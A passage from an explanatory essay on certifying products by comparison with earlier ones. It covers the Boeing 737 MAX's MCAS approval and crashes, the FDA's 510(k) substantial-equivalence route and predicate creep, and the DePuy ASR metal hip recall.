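Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser, in which an electrical fault makes the tail move by itself. Pilots were already trained to respond to this by using two switches to cut off power to the stabiliser motor. But a runaway stabiliser typically moves without stopping, while MCAS stopped and started. In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US, added that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the false alerts that a failed vane would also set off. Boeing had therefore tested the response to an easier emergency than a real failure would cause.

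### A new function under an old name

Boeing wanted 737-800 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which takes airlines time and money. Its contract with Southwest Airlines included a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to keep the MAX similar to the 737-800, and to present it as similar where it was not.

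Boeing treated MCAS as an extension of the 737-800's speed trim system, which moved the stabiliser automatically in some conditions. The Special Committee described MCAS in the same way, and noted that the existing flight-control system had 200 million hours of safe operation. Those hours were flown without MCAS, so they were evidence only about the old function. Notes from a June 2013 Boeing meeting recorded a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function could mean more certification and training work. Those present proposed using the name inside the company and describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim.

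A military tanker based on the Boeing 767 had an earlier version of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the MAX version was different enough that Boeing should have clearly presented it to the FAA as new. The team also could not rule out that MCAS in effect protected the aircraft against stalls. If so, its design would not have met the accepted guidance for such systems, because a single failure could activate it.

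During certification, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft manual for pilots, with the FAA's agreement. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA board that decided on training was not fully aware of MCAS and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. The board approved a computer-based course. In January 2021, to settle a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial. When a comparison depends on the maker's own list of differences, reviewers are unlikely to examine a difference that the maker leaves out, whether or not the omission is deliberate.

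### The two accidents

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali replaced the left vane on a Lion Air MAX 8. A repair shop in Florida had set the replacement wrongly, and it read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, the control column shook and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit, and the crew eventually cut off power to the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. Their entry in the maintenance log left out some of what had happened.

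The aircraft took off again the next morning as Lion Air flight 610, with a new crew who had never heard of MCAS. The captain countered the software more than 20 times while the first officer searched for the right checklist. The captain then handed over the controls. The first officer made shorter corrections, and the stabiliser was further out of position after each one. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). All 189 people on board died.

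This aircraft had no working alert to warn the crew when the two vanes gave different readings. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard, but the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for handling a runaway stabiliser in these conditions. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a correction the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

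On 10 March 2019, the left vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. This crew knew about MCAS, and after it had activated twice they cut off power to the stabiliser. They could then move it only with a hand wheel. Because the engines were still at take-off power, the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the wheel against the force of the air. When they switched the stabiliser's power back on, MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived into a field six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later found that the wheel in Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce these forces.

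China, the European Union and many other authorities grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March.

### What the investigators concluded

| Investigators | Published | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB | September 2019 | Boeing's tests of pilot response left out the alerts that a sensor failure would set off |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review | October 2019 | Boeing and the FAA followed the changed product rule, which did not make them examine the aircraft as a whole |
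| Indonesian investigators | October 2019 | Nine factors contributed, including the single sensor, wrong assumptions about pilots, poor maintenance records and the crew's performance |
| Special Committee | January 2020 | The approval system is effective but should take more account of human factors and accumulated changes |
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure | September 2020 | Boeing made faulty assumptions and was not open about them, and the FAA's oversight was grossly insufficient |
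| Ethiopian investigators | December 2022 | MCAS, acting on false sensor data, caused the crash |

The main technical dispute is over the pilots' role. The Indonesian investigators counted the crew's handling and communication among the causes. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a central part in the Ethiopian crash, but complained that the Ethiopian report said too little about the crew's performance. It also thought that a collision, probably with a bird, damaged the vane, while the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault. Neither point does much to excuse the design, because vanes will sometimes fail and some crews will respond badly.

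The reviews of the approval process differ more in tone than in facts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review and the Special Committee both found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for approving a changed aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in a report written by its Democratic staff, considered two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules clear evidence of a fundamentally flawed system. The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

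The Special Committee pointed instead to the fall in deaths on US airlines, from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. This is weak evidence about the approval of the MAX, because both MAX crashes happened abroad and most of the US passengers flew in older designs.

### How much was due to the comparison?

Faulty safety analysis is the main explanation for what went wrong with MCAS. Because MCAS was new, the rule did not exempt it from current system safety requirements. Boeing still relied on one sensor, did not properly reassess the hazard when the software's authority quadrupled, and expected too much of pilots. It could have made all of these mistakes on a completely new aircraft. Its assumptions about pilots, for example, came from guidance for airliners in general.

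Boeing had made a comparable mistake on a new aircraft, the 787, which received a new type certificate from the FAA in 2011. Boeing had estimated that the 787's batteries would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries overheated in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours, and the FAA grounded the fleet.

Delegation made such errors harder to catch. The FAA allows approved employees of a manufacturer to check compliance on its behalf. It initially delegated 35 of the MAX's 93 certification plans to Boeing, and delegated more as the project went on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted about 1,500 people in the Boeing unit that did this work. The FAA office that supervised the unit had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and also covered Boeing's other airliners. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS,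 but later delegated it to Boeing. The review team found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who checked compliance for the FAA, and believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

The Special Committee disagreed with the joint team about how well the FAA had judged its own role. It found the agency's decisions on what to delegate appropriate, and warned against dismantling the delegation system because the FAA could not do all the work itself. On MCAS, the joint team's view is better supported, because the team had examined the certification documents in detail, while the committee's task was to review the process. But delegation is a separate matter from approval by comparison with an earlier aircraft, since Boeing used the same arrangement for the 787, which was a new design.

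The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether requiring a new type certificate would have made the MAX safer. The experts consistently answered that it would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. Many of them worked for Boeing, the FAA or trade associations and so had a stake in the existing system, though the committee also met pilots' unions and NASA. The committee itself concluded, more cautiously, that a product should be as safe as practicable whichever kind of certificate it has. It also wanted the FAA to examine more closely how new parts interact with old ones and how many changes over time affect safety.

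The experts' answer is plausible. A full examination of the same aircraft would have involved a great deal of effort on doors, wings and hydraulics that had worked for decades, and the same poor analysis of MCAS might well have passed. But it would have required a modern alerting system, unless the FAA had granted an exemption, and it would have made it harder to treat the vanes as old parts that needed no further thought.

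But much of the MAX's commercial appeal lay in quick approval and minimal pilot training. Without these, Boeing might have designed a new airliner with taller landing gear, which would not have needed its engines in that position and perhaps would not have needed MCAS either. The prospect of approval by comparison influenced the design from the start, and looking only at how well the FAA examined the result would not reveal this effect.

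Approval by similarity does not by itself lead to disaster. Airbus also put larger engines on an old design, and European regulators approved the A320neo as a changed A320 in 2015. It has had no similar accidents. The A320 stands higher off the ground and had computer-controlled flight from the beginning, so larger engines were easier to accommodate. The same procedure was therefore safer for a design further from its limits. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the FAA had no criteria for recognising when an old design could no longer support newer safety standards.

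### The MAX since the crashes

The FAA's review of Boeing's corrections (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activation as the first two safety issues. MCAS now compares the readings from both vanes and stays off if the readings differ by more than a few degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser too far for a pilot to hold the nose up with the column. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding, and required pilots to train in a simulator first.

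The MAX kept its older alerting system. In the certification law of December 2020, Congress barred the FAA from approving any new airliner model after two years unless it had a modern alerting system. Boeing expected the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10 to be approved by then, but they were not. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if all MAX models had similar cockpits. This is a reasonable concern, since crews move between models, but it also made the old system in the earlier models a reason to keep it in the later ones.

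Congress waived the deadline in December 2022 and required added safety features in return. The FAA lists these as a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system" and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed alerts, or equivalents. The synthetic system calculates the angle from other flight data. If the aircraft's two vanes disagree, this third value can help show which one is wrong. In Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), the company's deputy chief 737 pilot said that crews currently have to work through an extensive checklist when the angle-of-attack system fails, and that the upgrade will make this much simpler.

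The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review. It required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts, and a new engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Quartz reported that, a few weeks earlier, the agency had again allowed Boeing to certify finished MAX aircraft as airworthy, a power it had withdrawn in 2019.

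The FAA then certified the MAX 10 on 20 October. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, it is the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, and Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights for the certification. Both models still received amended certificates. Boeing has 1,555 orders for the MAX 10, and Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, expects deliveries to begin in 2027.

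The approval of the MAX 10 also triggered deadlines for the other MAX models. From October 2027, every newly built MAX must have the added safety features before it can receive an airworthiness certificate, and airlines have until October 2029 to fit them to the MAX aircraft they already fly.

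## The 510(k) route for medical devices: substantial equivalence to a predicate

Each part of a changed aircraft must still meet a written safety standard, even if the standard is old. The FDA has written few such standards for medical devices, so it relies much more on comparison. Before selling a new device, a maker usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it grants 510(k) clearance, named after the section of the law that requires makers to notify the agency at least 90 days before sales begin.

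About two-thirds of new devices need no review before sale. Of the rest, about 98% go through the 510(k) route (Shapiro, 2014, *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*). In fiscal year 2013 the FDA cleared 2,895 devices this way and gave 44 others premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

### A temporary measure that became the main route

Before 1976, companies could sell most medical devices in the United States without any review. That year Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which sort devices into three classes by risk.

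| Class | Risk | Example | Usual requirement before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Tube that delivers oxygen through the nose | None |
| II | Moderate | Dialysis machine | 510(k) clearance |
| III | High, or not yet known | Replacement heart valve | Premarket approval |

In 1976, more than 1,700 types of device were already on sale, and Congress let them stay on the market while the FDA classified them. Any new device went into class III automatically, so a competitor with a nearly identical product would have needed full approval. This would have given existing makers a large advantage. Congress therefore allowed a new device onto the market on the same terms as an old one if the two were substantially equivalent, which made those older devices the first predicates.

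Congress expected this arrangement to play a small part for a few years. The FDA was meant to write performance standards for class II devices and require full approval for class III. But it wrote few standards, and classifying the old types took more than a decade. Until the FDA dealt with a high-risk type individually, new versions could still use the 510(k) route. Hines and colleagues tracked 135 such types and found that the FDA had finished with only 38% of them by Congress's 1996 deadline. In 2010, 22 still remained. The FDA never classified some types from before 1976, and 24x7 reported that in June 2026 the agency exempted five more of these from 510(k) notification.

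The 1976 law did not define substantial equivalence. In its report, a House committee wanted a fairly narrow meaning, under which a device with a different material, design or energy source would go into class III. The FDA's definition, published in 1986, was more permissive, and Congress wrote it into law in 1990. Congress also let makers use a recently cleared device as a predicate without tracing its chain of predicates back to 1976. This made it easier to keep up with new technology, but nobody had to check how much a device differed from the first one in its chain.

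### How the FDA decides whether two devices are equivalent

Reviewers first check that the predicate is legally eligible. It can be a device from before 1976 whose type does not yet require premarket approval, a device that the FDA has moved down from class III, or one it has already cleared. A maker may name several predicates to combine their features, but the new device must pass the whole comparison with each.

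The new device must also have the same intended use as the predicate, meaning the same general purpose, such as replacing a knee joint. The two devices can be for different diseases or patients, but sometimes that difference makes the intended use different too. Suppose the FDA has cleared a device for destroying heart tissue during surgery, and the maker of a new device claims that destroying the tissue in a certain pattern will cure an irregular heartbeat. The FDA would probably treat this as a different use, because the maker would need a study of patients to support the claim.

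Whether a new device counts as equivalent to an earlier one depends largely on how broadly the FDA describes their use. Cytori Therapeutics wanted to compare devices that extract stem cells from fat with devices that collect cells from blood and bone marrow. It argued that all of them obtain cells from tissue. The FDA replied that fat was a different tissue, so extracting cells from it was a different use, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2013.

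The agency had been more generous to Menaflex, a collagen implant for damaged knee cartilage. Its maker, ReGen, first ran a randomised trial to support premarket approval, but the implant showed no benefit on any of the three main measures. ReGen then presented it as a surgical mesh, like those used to repair hernias, which made the failed trial largely irrelevant. An FDA reviewer objected that none of the predicates was used in a weight-bearing joint. ReGen argued that the agency should judge how well the implant worked as a mesh, for example how firmly it held stitches, and not how patients fared. The FDA refused twice, then cleared Menaflex in December 2008. The following year the agency criticised its own handling of the case and reported intense pressure from the company and its supporters in Congress.

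If the intended use is the same, reviewers compare materials, design, energy source and other features. A device with the same technology passes at this point. If the technology differs significantly, reviewers ask whether the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A new coating on a knee implant does not, because reviewers still need to know whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays in place. But a device that keeps a patient's airway open by applying suction to the outside of the neck would raise different questions if its predicate worked from inside the throat. The suction could affect nerves that the older device never touched, so the FDA would find the two not equivalent.

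When a new device differs from its predicate in ways that raise only familiar questions, the FDA looks at performance data. It checks that scientific methods exist to measure the effect of the differences, and that the results show the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests of properties such as strength, wear and sterility, though some comes from animal tests. According to FDA figures cited by Shapiro, the agency's main device office requests clinical data for under 10% of submissions.

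A submission can now run to thousands of pages, so the average of 20 staff hours per review reported in 1987 is badly out of date. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has committed to cutting total time to a decision from 128 calendar days in 2023 to 112 in 2027.

A device that fails the comparison stays in class III unless its maker can supply missing data or use the *de novo* route. In a *de novo* review, the FDA examines a new type of moderate-risk device that has no predicate and decides what controls it needs. The device can then serve as a predicate for others, which is a better starting point for a chain than the unexamined devices of 1976. But the evidence can still be weak. Hines and colleagues describe a magnetic treatment for depression that the FDA found not equivalent to electroconvulsive therapy. In its trial, the device beat a sham treatment by 1.7 points on a 60-point scale,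 and the difference became statistically significant only after the company excluded six patients. The device still reached the market through the *de novo* route.

### When a recalled device can still be a predicate

By law, a device cannot be a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market on its own initiative, or if a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. Both are rare. Makers start almost all recalls themselves, and many recalls correct a fault without withdrawing the product. A recalled device can therefore usually remain a predicate, as can one its maker chose to stop selling.

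*Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) found, for example, that every machine then on the market for giving patients nitric oxide gas descended from one that had been recalled over design flaws. The later machines may still have been safe, because a successor may correct the fault that caused a recall. Reviewers often ask for data on known problems with earlier devices, but the legal definition of equivalence does not itself require the maker to show that it has fixed them.

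The FDA has also rescinded about 100 clearances since the programme began, because of gross safety problems, faulty procedure or fraudulent data. Its legal power to do so was uncertain when Shapiro wrote. A device whose clearance is rescinded can no longer serve as a predicate, but devices already cleared by comparison with it do not automatically lose their clearances. Makers of generic drugs, by contrast, can lose their approvals when a reference drug proves unsafe. To cover every device of a type, the FDA can move the type into class III and require all the manufacturers to apply for premarket approval, as it proposed in 2014 for one use of surgical mesh.

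### From a drug test to a tumour test

The term "predicate creep" was in use by about 2009. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) takes its definition from the FDA's review of the Menaflex decision and the Institute of Medicine's 2011 report. The definition covers repeated small changes in technology and in the part of the body treated.

Hines and colleagues traced a chain of predicates from a test for illicit drugs, through software for autoimmune disease, to a test for the origin of tumours. In both comparisons, the earlier product was a legal predicate because the FDA had already cleared it.

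The requirement for the same intended use is harder to meet. The three products share a use only if it is described broadly, as software that compares a sample with a database to help identify what is in it or what is wrong with the patient. Their specific uses are detecting drugs, diagnosing autoimmune disease and locating the source of a cancer, and no two of these match. If the FDA had been as specific as it later was with Cytori, neither the second nor the third product would have been found substantially equivalent to its predicate.

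The technology also changed at the second link, from tests on blood serum to measurements of gene activity. Each time, the general question is how often the software picks the right match. But the tumour test also raises narrower questions, such as what happens when a cancer comes from a tissue that is not in the database. A mistake could lead doctors to treat a patient for the wrong kind of cancer.

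A maker could answer these questions by trying the test on many tumours whose origin is already known. Such data would be good evidence even if the drug test had never existed. The predicate would then add almost nothing to the case for safety, and would matter mainly because it gave the maker a faster route. Hines and colleagues offer the chain as an illustration and do not report that the tumour test was inaccurate.

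### How a surgical robot descended from freezing probes

In February 2009, the FDA cleared the da Vinci Si, a system for keyhole surgery in which the surgeon controls robotic arms that hold the instruments. Lefkovich and Rothenberg looked up its predicates in the FDA's public records, then the predicates of those predicates, and so on. They found 50 different devices, the oldest cleared in 1981. The same devices appeared repeatedly on different paths, so the full map of predicates had 2,618 entries.

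Lefkovich and Rothenberg compared the devices by their FDA product codes, because comparing the engineering of them all would have taken a long time and required details that makers do not publish. Devices with the same code are supposed to share an intended use and similar technology, so where the code changes, the use or technology may have changed too. The da Vinci Si's ancestry had 15 codes and five main branches. The table shows the broad changes along two lines of descent.

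| Earlier devices | Later devices | Change in purpose | Change in technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing probes, from 1981 | Microwave and other electrosurgical tools | From freezing tissue to cutting, sealing or destroying it | Heat replaces cold |
| Microwave and other electrosurgical tools | Robotic systems | One surgical task becomes one of many | The tool becomes part of a computer-controlled system |
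| General keyhole-surgery instruments, 1990s | Monarch manipulator, 1997 | From single tasks to a set of tasks | One system includes custom versions of several instruments |
| Monarch manipulator, 1997 | First da Vinci control system, 2000 | Still keyhole surgery | Computer-controlled instruments, with a new product code |
| First da Vinci control system, 2000 | da Vinci Si, 2009 | Little change in the official purpose | New models and added instruments |

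One of the Monarch's predicates was a surgical sponge, because the system included a sponge of its own. The FDA's broadest description of the da Vinci surgical robot is "endoscope and accessories", the same as for a simple viewing instrument. Surgeons use the robot to operate, but a description this broad makes the purpose appear hardly to have changed.

The largest changes came from combining well-understood devices rather than from gradual changes along a single line of devices. Combining devices creates a different problem from the one in the ten-step example, where each product was slightly worse than the last. Every component of a robot may be as good as its predicate, yet nobody learns from the old devices how the components work together. Lefkovich and Rothenberg think the FDA probably asked for additional testing of the da Vinci. They also suggest that a company could seek clearance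 for a "step" device just to use it as a predicate for a more novel one, but they do not show that any company has done so.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg could not establish whether the changes made the robot less safe. The public summaries contain little about the technology or the evidence, and the two had no record of the FDA reviewers' reasoning. They also did not know whether the agency or the maker had chosen each product code, or whether a new code sometimes reflected an administrative need. Some predicates were missing from the records. The da Vinci had been on the market for more than 15 years without a major recall, and the FDA began to change how it reviews surgical robots in 2014, after it had cleared the Si. The study is therefore good evidence that the 510(k) route can produce a very different kind of device, but not that the device was bad.

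Gaps in the records make most chains hard to follow. In *Mapping the Predicate Chain of 510(k) Devices*, Robles (2021) tried to trace the predicates of the 532 orthopaedic devices that the FDA cleared in 2020. He could follow only about 9% of the devices completely through four links. More than 96% of the distinct devices three links back had also gone through the 510(k) route, so full reviews were rare among the predicates he could trace.

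Pai tried to measure how much devices differ from their predicates by comparing the wording of their summaries. The average similarity had not changed much since 2003. This is some evidence that the FDA has not become more lenient, although wording is a crude measure of technology. Predicate creep remains a concern because small differences still add up over successive devices.

### Does the 510(k) route test safety?

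The Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* that the FDA had reviewed a pacemaker lead for equivalence, not safety. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which the FDA had asked how to improve the programme, argued that the 510(k) route could not become an evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as a maker only had to match some previously cleared device. It advised replacing the route, but did not claim that the devices on the market were dangerous.

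Shapiro, a lawyer in private practice, replies that both descriptions are obsolete. The FDA cleared the pacemaker lead in 1982. The 1990 law later confirmed that the agency could demand laboratory or clinical data, and it required a device with different technology to be as safe and effective as its predicate. Under FDA guidance from 2014, the more a device differs from its predicate in ways that may affect safety, the more evidence its maker needs. Reviewers today therefore examine safety where a device differs from its predicate.

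This is a sensible use of effort for most moderate-risk devices, because their important properties can be tested separately. A maker that changes the plastic in a dialysis tube can check whether the new material is strong, sterile and harmless to blood, and repeating a trial of dialysis would add very little. The argument is weaker when safety depends on how parts interact, as it did with the 737 MAX's sensor and software and with the metal hip implants discussed in the next section.

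Shapiro also argues that standards rise over time. When older devices cause harm, reviewers can ask the makers of new ones for tests that the predicates never had to pass. Makers also have a reason to choose recent predicates, because they must submit more data when the technology differs more. In his sample of 200 clearances, the median age of a predicate was 53 months. But the law requires a new device only to match its predicate, so any improvement depends on reviewers and the market. The FDA cannot simply disregard an earlier clearance. Shapiro considers this a strength because makers can predict what the agency will accept, but it also makes a mistaken clearance harder to correct.

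Premarket approval does not guarantee good evidence either. Hines and colleagues, critics of the 510(k) route who worked for the consumer group Public Citizen, describe an implanted nerve stimulator for depression that failed on the main measure of its only randomised trial. The head of the FDA's device centre approved it over the objections of more than 20 agency scientists and officials. Replacing the 510(k) route with premarket approval would not by itself remove poor judgement or outside pressure.

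Shapiro has the better case on how review works in practice, and *Lohr* is a poor guide to what FDA staff do today. But he does not fully answer the Institute, because good data on how a new device differs from an old one are reassuring only if the old one is safe. There is decent reason to think it is safe if doctors have used that type of device for decades without much change, but much less reason for a new combination such as a surgical robot. Shapiro adds that the FDA would know if unsafe devices had caused a public health crisis, but the Institute found the data on harm after sale too thin to support such confidence.

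Critics and defenders of the 510(k) route agree more about its secrecy. Manufacturers write the public summaries and tend to keep them vague. Shapiro proposed that the FDA publish its reviewers' memoranda on every clearance, as its office for diagnostic tests already did. Outsiders could then see which differences from the predicate a reviewer noticed and what evidence the reviewer used to resolve them.

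### Attempts to steer makers towards better predicates

In November 2018 the FDA announced that it wanted makers to rely on more modern predicates. It considered publishing a list of devices it had cleared by comparison with older ones, and proposed ten years as a starting point for calling a predicate old. After public comment it dropped the focus on age. As FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains, an old implant may have a long record of safe use. For software, a recent predicate is often better because it is more likely to have modern security features.

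The 2023 document, a draft, instead recommends that makers look for four qualities in a predicate:

- Its maker tested it by well-established methods.
- It continues to perform safely in use, judging by reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions.
- It has no unresolved safety problem that stems from its design or the way people use it.
- It has not had a recall because of its design.

If no such predicate exists, the draft recommends that the maker explain how the new device deals with the known problems, and that it describe its choice of predicate in the public summary. These recommendations do not change the legal test, so a maker could still choose a recalled predicate. BioWorld nevertheless predicted that industry might see the draft as little more than an attempt to restrict the choice of predicates. The advice would probably help most with known faults and less with predicate creep,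 because every device in a chain can have a clean record while the purpose gradually changes.

The FDA has also promoted an optional performance-based route, which it set up in 2019 for certain well-understood types of device. The maker still names a predicate, but instead of testing the two devices side by side, it can show that its own meets performance levels set by the FDA. A fixed level prevents small declines in measured performance from accumulating over successive devices, much as comparing every version with the original did in the ten-step example. The route works only where experts know what to measure, so it is least useful for the novel combinations that cause the most concern.

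The draft on choosing predicates has made little progress. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it under "Under Construction", below two higher-priority lists, along with two companion drafts from 2023, one on clinical data and one on implants. The agency published its plans for fiscal year 2027 on 1 October 2026. The top priorities described in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) include guidance on AI-enabled devices and a final version of new draft guidance on surgical robots, but not guidance on choosing predicates.

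## Metal hip implants and surgical mesh: two chains that ended in withdrawn products

The FDA's draft advice to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems helps only after someone has found the problem. An implant can take years to fail, and by then the FDA may have cleared several newer devices by comparison with it. This happened with a metal hip that DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled in 2010, and with the ProteGen sling, a strip of mesh for urinary incontinence that Boston Scientific recalled in 1999. The hip combined features that the FDA had accepted separately, while the FDA cleared dozens of later products through comparisons that led back to the sling.

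### A hip built from accepted features

In a total hip replacement, the surgeon fixes a stem in the thigh bone, attaches a ball to it, and sets a cup in the pelvis to hold the ball. The cup often has a plastic lining, but in a metal-on-metal hip the ball rubs against metal. Large metal balls were expected to reduce wear and dislocations. According to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*, surgeons implanted more than a million metal-on-metal joints worldwide.

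These hips were in class III, but the FDA had not yet required premarket approval for them, so DePuy could use the 510(k) route for its Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) hip. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* shows that the agency received the submission in March 2004 and cleared the hip 17 months later, in August 2005.

DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) for the ASR hip lists three predicates: DePuy's own Pinnacle metal cup liners, a metal-on-metal hip from Wright Medical, and the Ultima set of balls and sleeves. DePuy took the ASR's sleeves, which join the ball to the stem, from the Ultima set. The ASR's cup was a single piece of cobalt-chromium alloy with no separate liner, and its balls measured 39 to 55 mm across.

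In January 2008 the FDA cleared a second cup, the ASR 300, partly by comparison with the first. In July it cleared the ASR XL, with balls of up to 63 mm, by comparison with seven devices, including both earlier ASR cups. DePuy's submission, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, described the change as "simply being made to add additional cup sizes" and contained no clinical data. Surgeons had by then been implanting ASR hips for about four years, and the most useful evidence would have been how those patients were doing, but a comparison of designs did not require it.

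In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) used FDA records to trace the ASR XL's predicates back more than five decades. They found 95 devices, including 52 cup components and 15 balls and sleeves. The lines ended at three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three remained legal predicates, although they had long since gone out of use because their recipients were much more likely to need another operation than patients with other hips.

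The ASR XL matched earlier devices in its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and, roughly, its large ball. But no earlier device had all three features, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate".

A split predicate can miss failures caused by two parts interacting. Suppose a new implant combines a type of cup that caused 2 failures per 1,000 hips a year in one predicate with a type of ball that caused 1 in another. A reviewer who adds these rates would expect 3. If the ball also wears badly against the cup, there will be more failures, which neither predicate could have revealed because neither had both parts.

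### Metal debris

The ball and cup of an ASR hip shed tiny metal particles as they rubbed together. *Framing the failure of medical implants* describes patients with unexplained pain and high levels of cobalt and chromium in their blood. Doctors have linked these high levels to inflammation around the joint and possibly to neurological and hormonal symptoms. Blood tests later showed that a hip could be failing even when the patient noticed no symptoms.

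Some direct evidence suggests that the combination of parts mattered. *Femoral diameter and stem type are independent risk factors for ARMD* studied 225 ASR XL hips with balls larger than 50 mm at one hospital, nearly all with one of three DePuy stems. The risk of a harmful reaction to metal debris depended on both the stem and the diameter of the ball. A laboratory test of the ball and cup alone would not have shown the effect of the stem.

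The surgeon's work also mattered. Doctors were to be especially watchful if a cup sat at an angle of more than 45 degrees, particularly with a small component. This shifts only a little of the blame from the design to the operation, because cups will sometimes end up at a steep angle, just as airline pilots will sometimes react slowly, and a design that tolerates little error will fail in ordinary use.

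### What the joint registries found

A national joint registry records hip and knee replacements and any later operation to replace the implant, called a revision. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL hips had needed revision within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. (These must have been the earlier sizes, since nobody could yet have had a hip from the July 2008 clearance for five years.)

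A single surgeon could easily miss a difference that large. Of 30 ASR patients, about four would need a revision within five years, compared with one of 30 typical hip patients. Three extra failures might be bad luck, but among 3,000 patients the same rates give 390 revisions instead of 90.

| Date | Clearance, warning or withdrawal |
|---|---|
| August 2005 | The FDA clears the first ASR total hip |
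| 2007 | The Australian registry reports high revision rates for the ASR |
| July 2008 | The FDA clears the larger ASR XL sizes |
| September 2008 | The Australian registry reports a high revision rate for the ASR XL |
| 2009 | DePuy withdraws the ASR XL in Australia |
| March 2010 | DePuy sends customers a safety notice |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls the ASR worldwide |
| March 2011 | The FDA posts the recall in its database |
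| August 2013 | The FDA closes the recall |

The 2007 warning may have concerned only the ASR resurfacing implant, which caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. Ardaugh and colleagues date the first report on the ASR XL later, to September 2008. But the two implants are closely related, and the warning came before the FDA cleared the larger sizes.

The worldwide recall came almost two years later. DePuy had already withdrawn the ASR XL in Australia but gave "declining demand" as the reason, which would not have alerted surgeons elsewhere to a safety problem. The FDA did not order makers of metal-on-metal hips to do follow-up studies until May 2011, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

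FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) covers only 46 units of one cup size. It gives the cause as "Device Design" and shows that the recall stayed open for three years. Recalling an implant mostly means monitoring the people who have it. Doctors were to stop using the ASR and check patients at least once a year for five years. If a blood test showed more than 7 parts per billion of cobalt or chromium, they were to repeat it three months later. Failures continued for years after the recall. Jin, Ran and colleagues followed 74 hips in China for an average of just over seven years, and surgeons had to revise 18 of them (*The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System*, 2019).

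Registry data also showed problems with more than one brand. RAPS reported on a study in *The Lancet* that found stemmed metal-on-metal hips failed more often than other types, with the failure rate rising by 2% for each extra millimetre of ball diameter. The study covered more than 400,000 implants and excluded the ASR, according to Citeline's *Metal-On-Metal Hips Get Failing Grade In New Registry Analysis*. If the increase compounds, a 55 mm ball would fail about 37% more often than a 39 mm one. Size therefore matters, but the difference is too small to explain the ASR's record by itself.

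### Would premarket approval have stopped the hip?

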